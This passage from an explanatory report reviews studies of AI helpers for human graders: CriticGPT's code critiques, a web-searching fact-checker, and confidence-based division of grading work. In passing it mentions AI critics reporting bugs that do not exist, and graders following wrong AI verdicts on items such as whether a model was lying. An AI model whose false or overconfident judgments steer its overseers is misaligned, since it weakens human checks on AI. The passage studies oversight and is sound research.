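AI can also help a grader find errors that she would otherwise miss. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. In most of the training data, a contractor planted a bug in the code and described it, then ranked several critiques of that code. She knew what the bug was, so she could tell which critiques had found it. Graders also agreed more with one another when they had a description of the bug.

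CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether an AI trained on the assisted grades would write better code, because the experiment was too expensive. They assumed it would, but the question remains open, even though their models are now long out of date. They also warned that AI critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If every grader uses the same critic, averaging their grades can't remove the errors it causes.

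Newer studies have examined what happens when the AI helping graders is wrong. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and they showed graders different parts of its work. On the 280 sentences it was least sure about, graders were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only its search results and quotations. Graders who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence did no better overall than unaided graders, because they followed the verdict even when it was wrong.

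*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. In the study, 416 online workers judged 3,957 items, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some workers saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale.

| Groups of three graders | Without help | With three candidate answers |
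|---|---|---|
| Right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right, where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right, on detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected the AI far less often on the items where they could have done so. A developer who looked only at the first row would have missed that difference. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused it. The workers also weren't experts. An expert might be better at resisting a wrong suggestion, although the teachers in the EduPanel study accepted or let pass more than half of the planted scores.

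Showing evidence without a verdict may stop helping as graders improve, though it looks like the safest kind of help. When Jain and colleagues repeated their study with more practised graders, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made graders worse. This fits the skin disease study, in which the list hindered experienced doctors.

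### Dividing the grading

Instead of helping a grader with every item, a developer can let the AI grade some items and people grade the others. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other sentences to people. Those were 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. On them the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority of people 71.3%, so the total rose by

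0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the people could see the AI's evidence. Some of that last gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences.

The method did worse in a test by Xu and colleagues on a mix of knowledge, reading and deception questions, where it scored only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone (69.3% against 68.9%). People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence couldn't be used to pick out the wrong ones.

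The items that Shi and colleagues chose left more room for improvement. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them, and always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the people's would have raised that to 78.0%. But across 260 set-ups, dividing the work averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results.

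Their data do give a reason to keep people involved. People's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's. A person is therefore a better check on an AI model than a second model of similar accuracy, if the developer can work out when to believe the person.

Setting a confidence threshold for dividing the grading requires known answers. Jain and colleagues could set one because they had a label for every sentence and could see that the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. For ten-year plans, nobody can yet check whether an AI is right 62% of the time when it reports 62% confidence. Dividing the grading therefore works best where feedback was already available.

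### What the helpers have been tested on

| Helper | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT | planted bugs, bugs that reviewers had caught, and contractors' opinions of its critiques |
| Fact-checker of Jain and colleagues | labels from careful human graders |
| GPT-5-mini, in the study by Xu and colleagues | answer keys of existing tests |
| Sonnet and Gemini, in the study by Shi and colleagues | answer keys and expert labels, at least 90% reliable |
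| EduPanel | one researcher's verdicts, and the experts' average scores |

None of these studies compared the helper's advice about a plan with how the plan turned out. The model that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on pairs of research ideas comes closest, because they compared its choices with benchmark results. But the accurate version of the model gave no reasons for its choices, so it couldn't help a grader judge the reasoning.

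A developer could test an AI that helps with long-range planning on plans that began years ago but whose results appeared only after the AI's training data ended. The AI can't have read the results, and the developer doesn't have to wait ten years for them. Few such results appear in any one year, though, and each new model has later training data, so the developer would have to start collecting cases again for almost every release.
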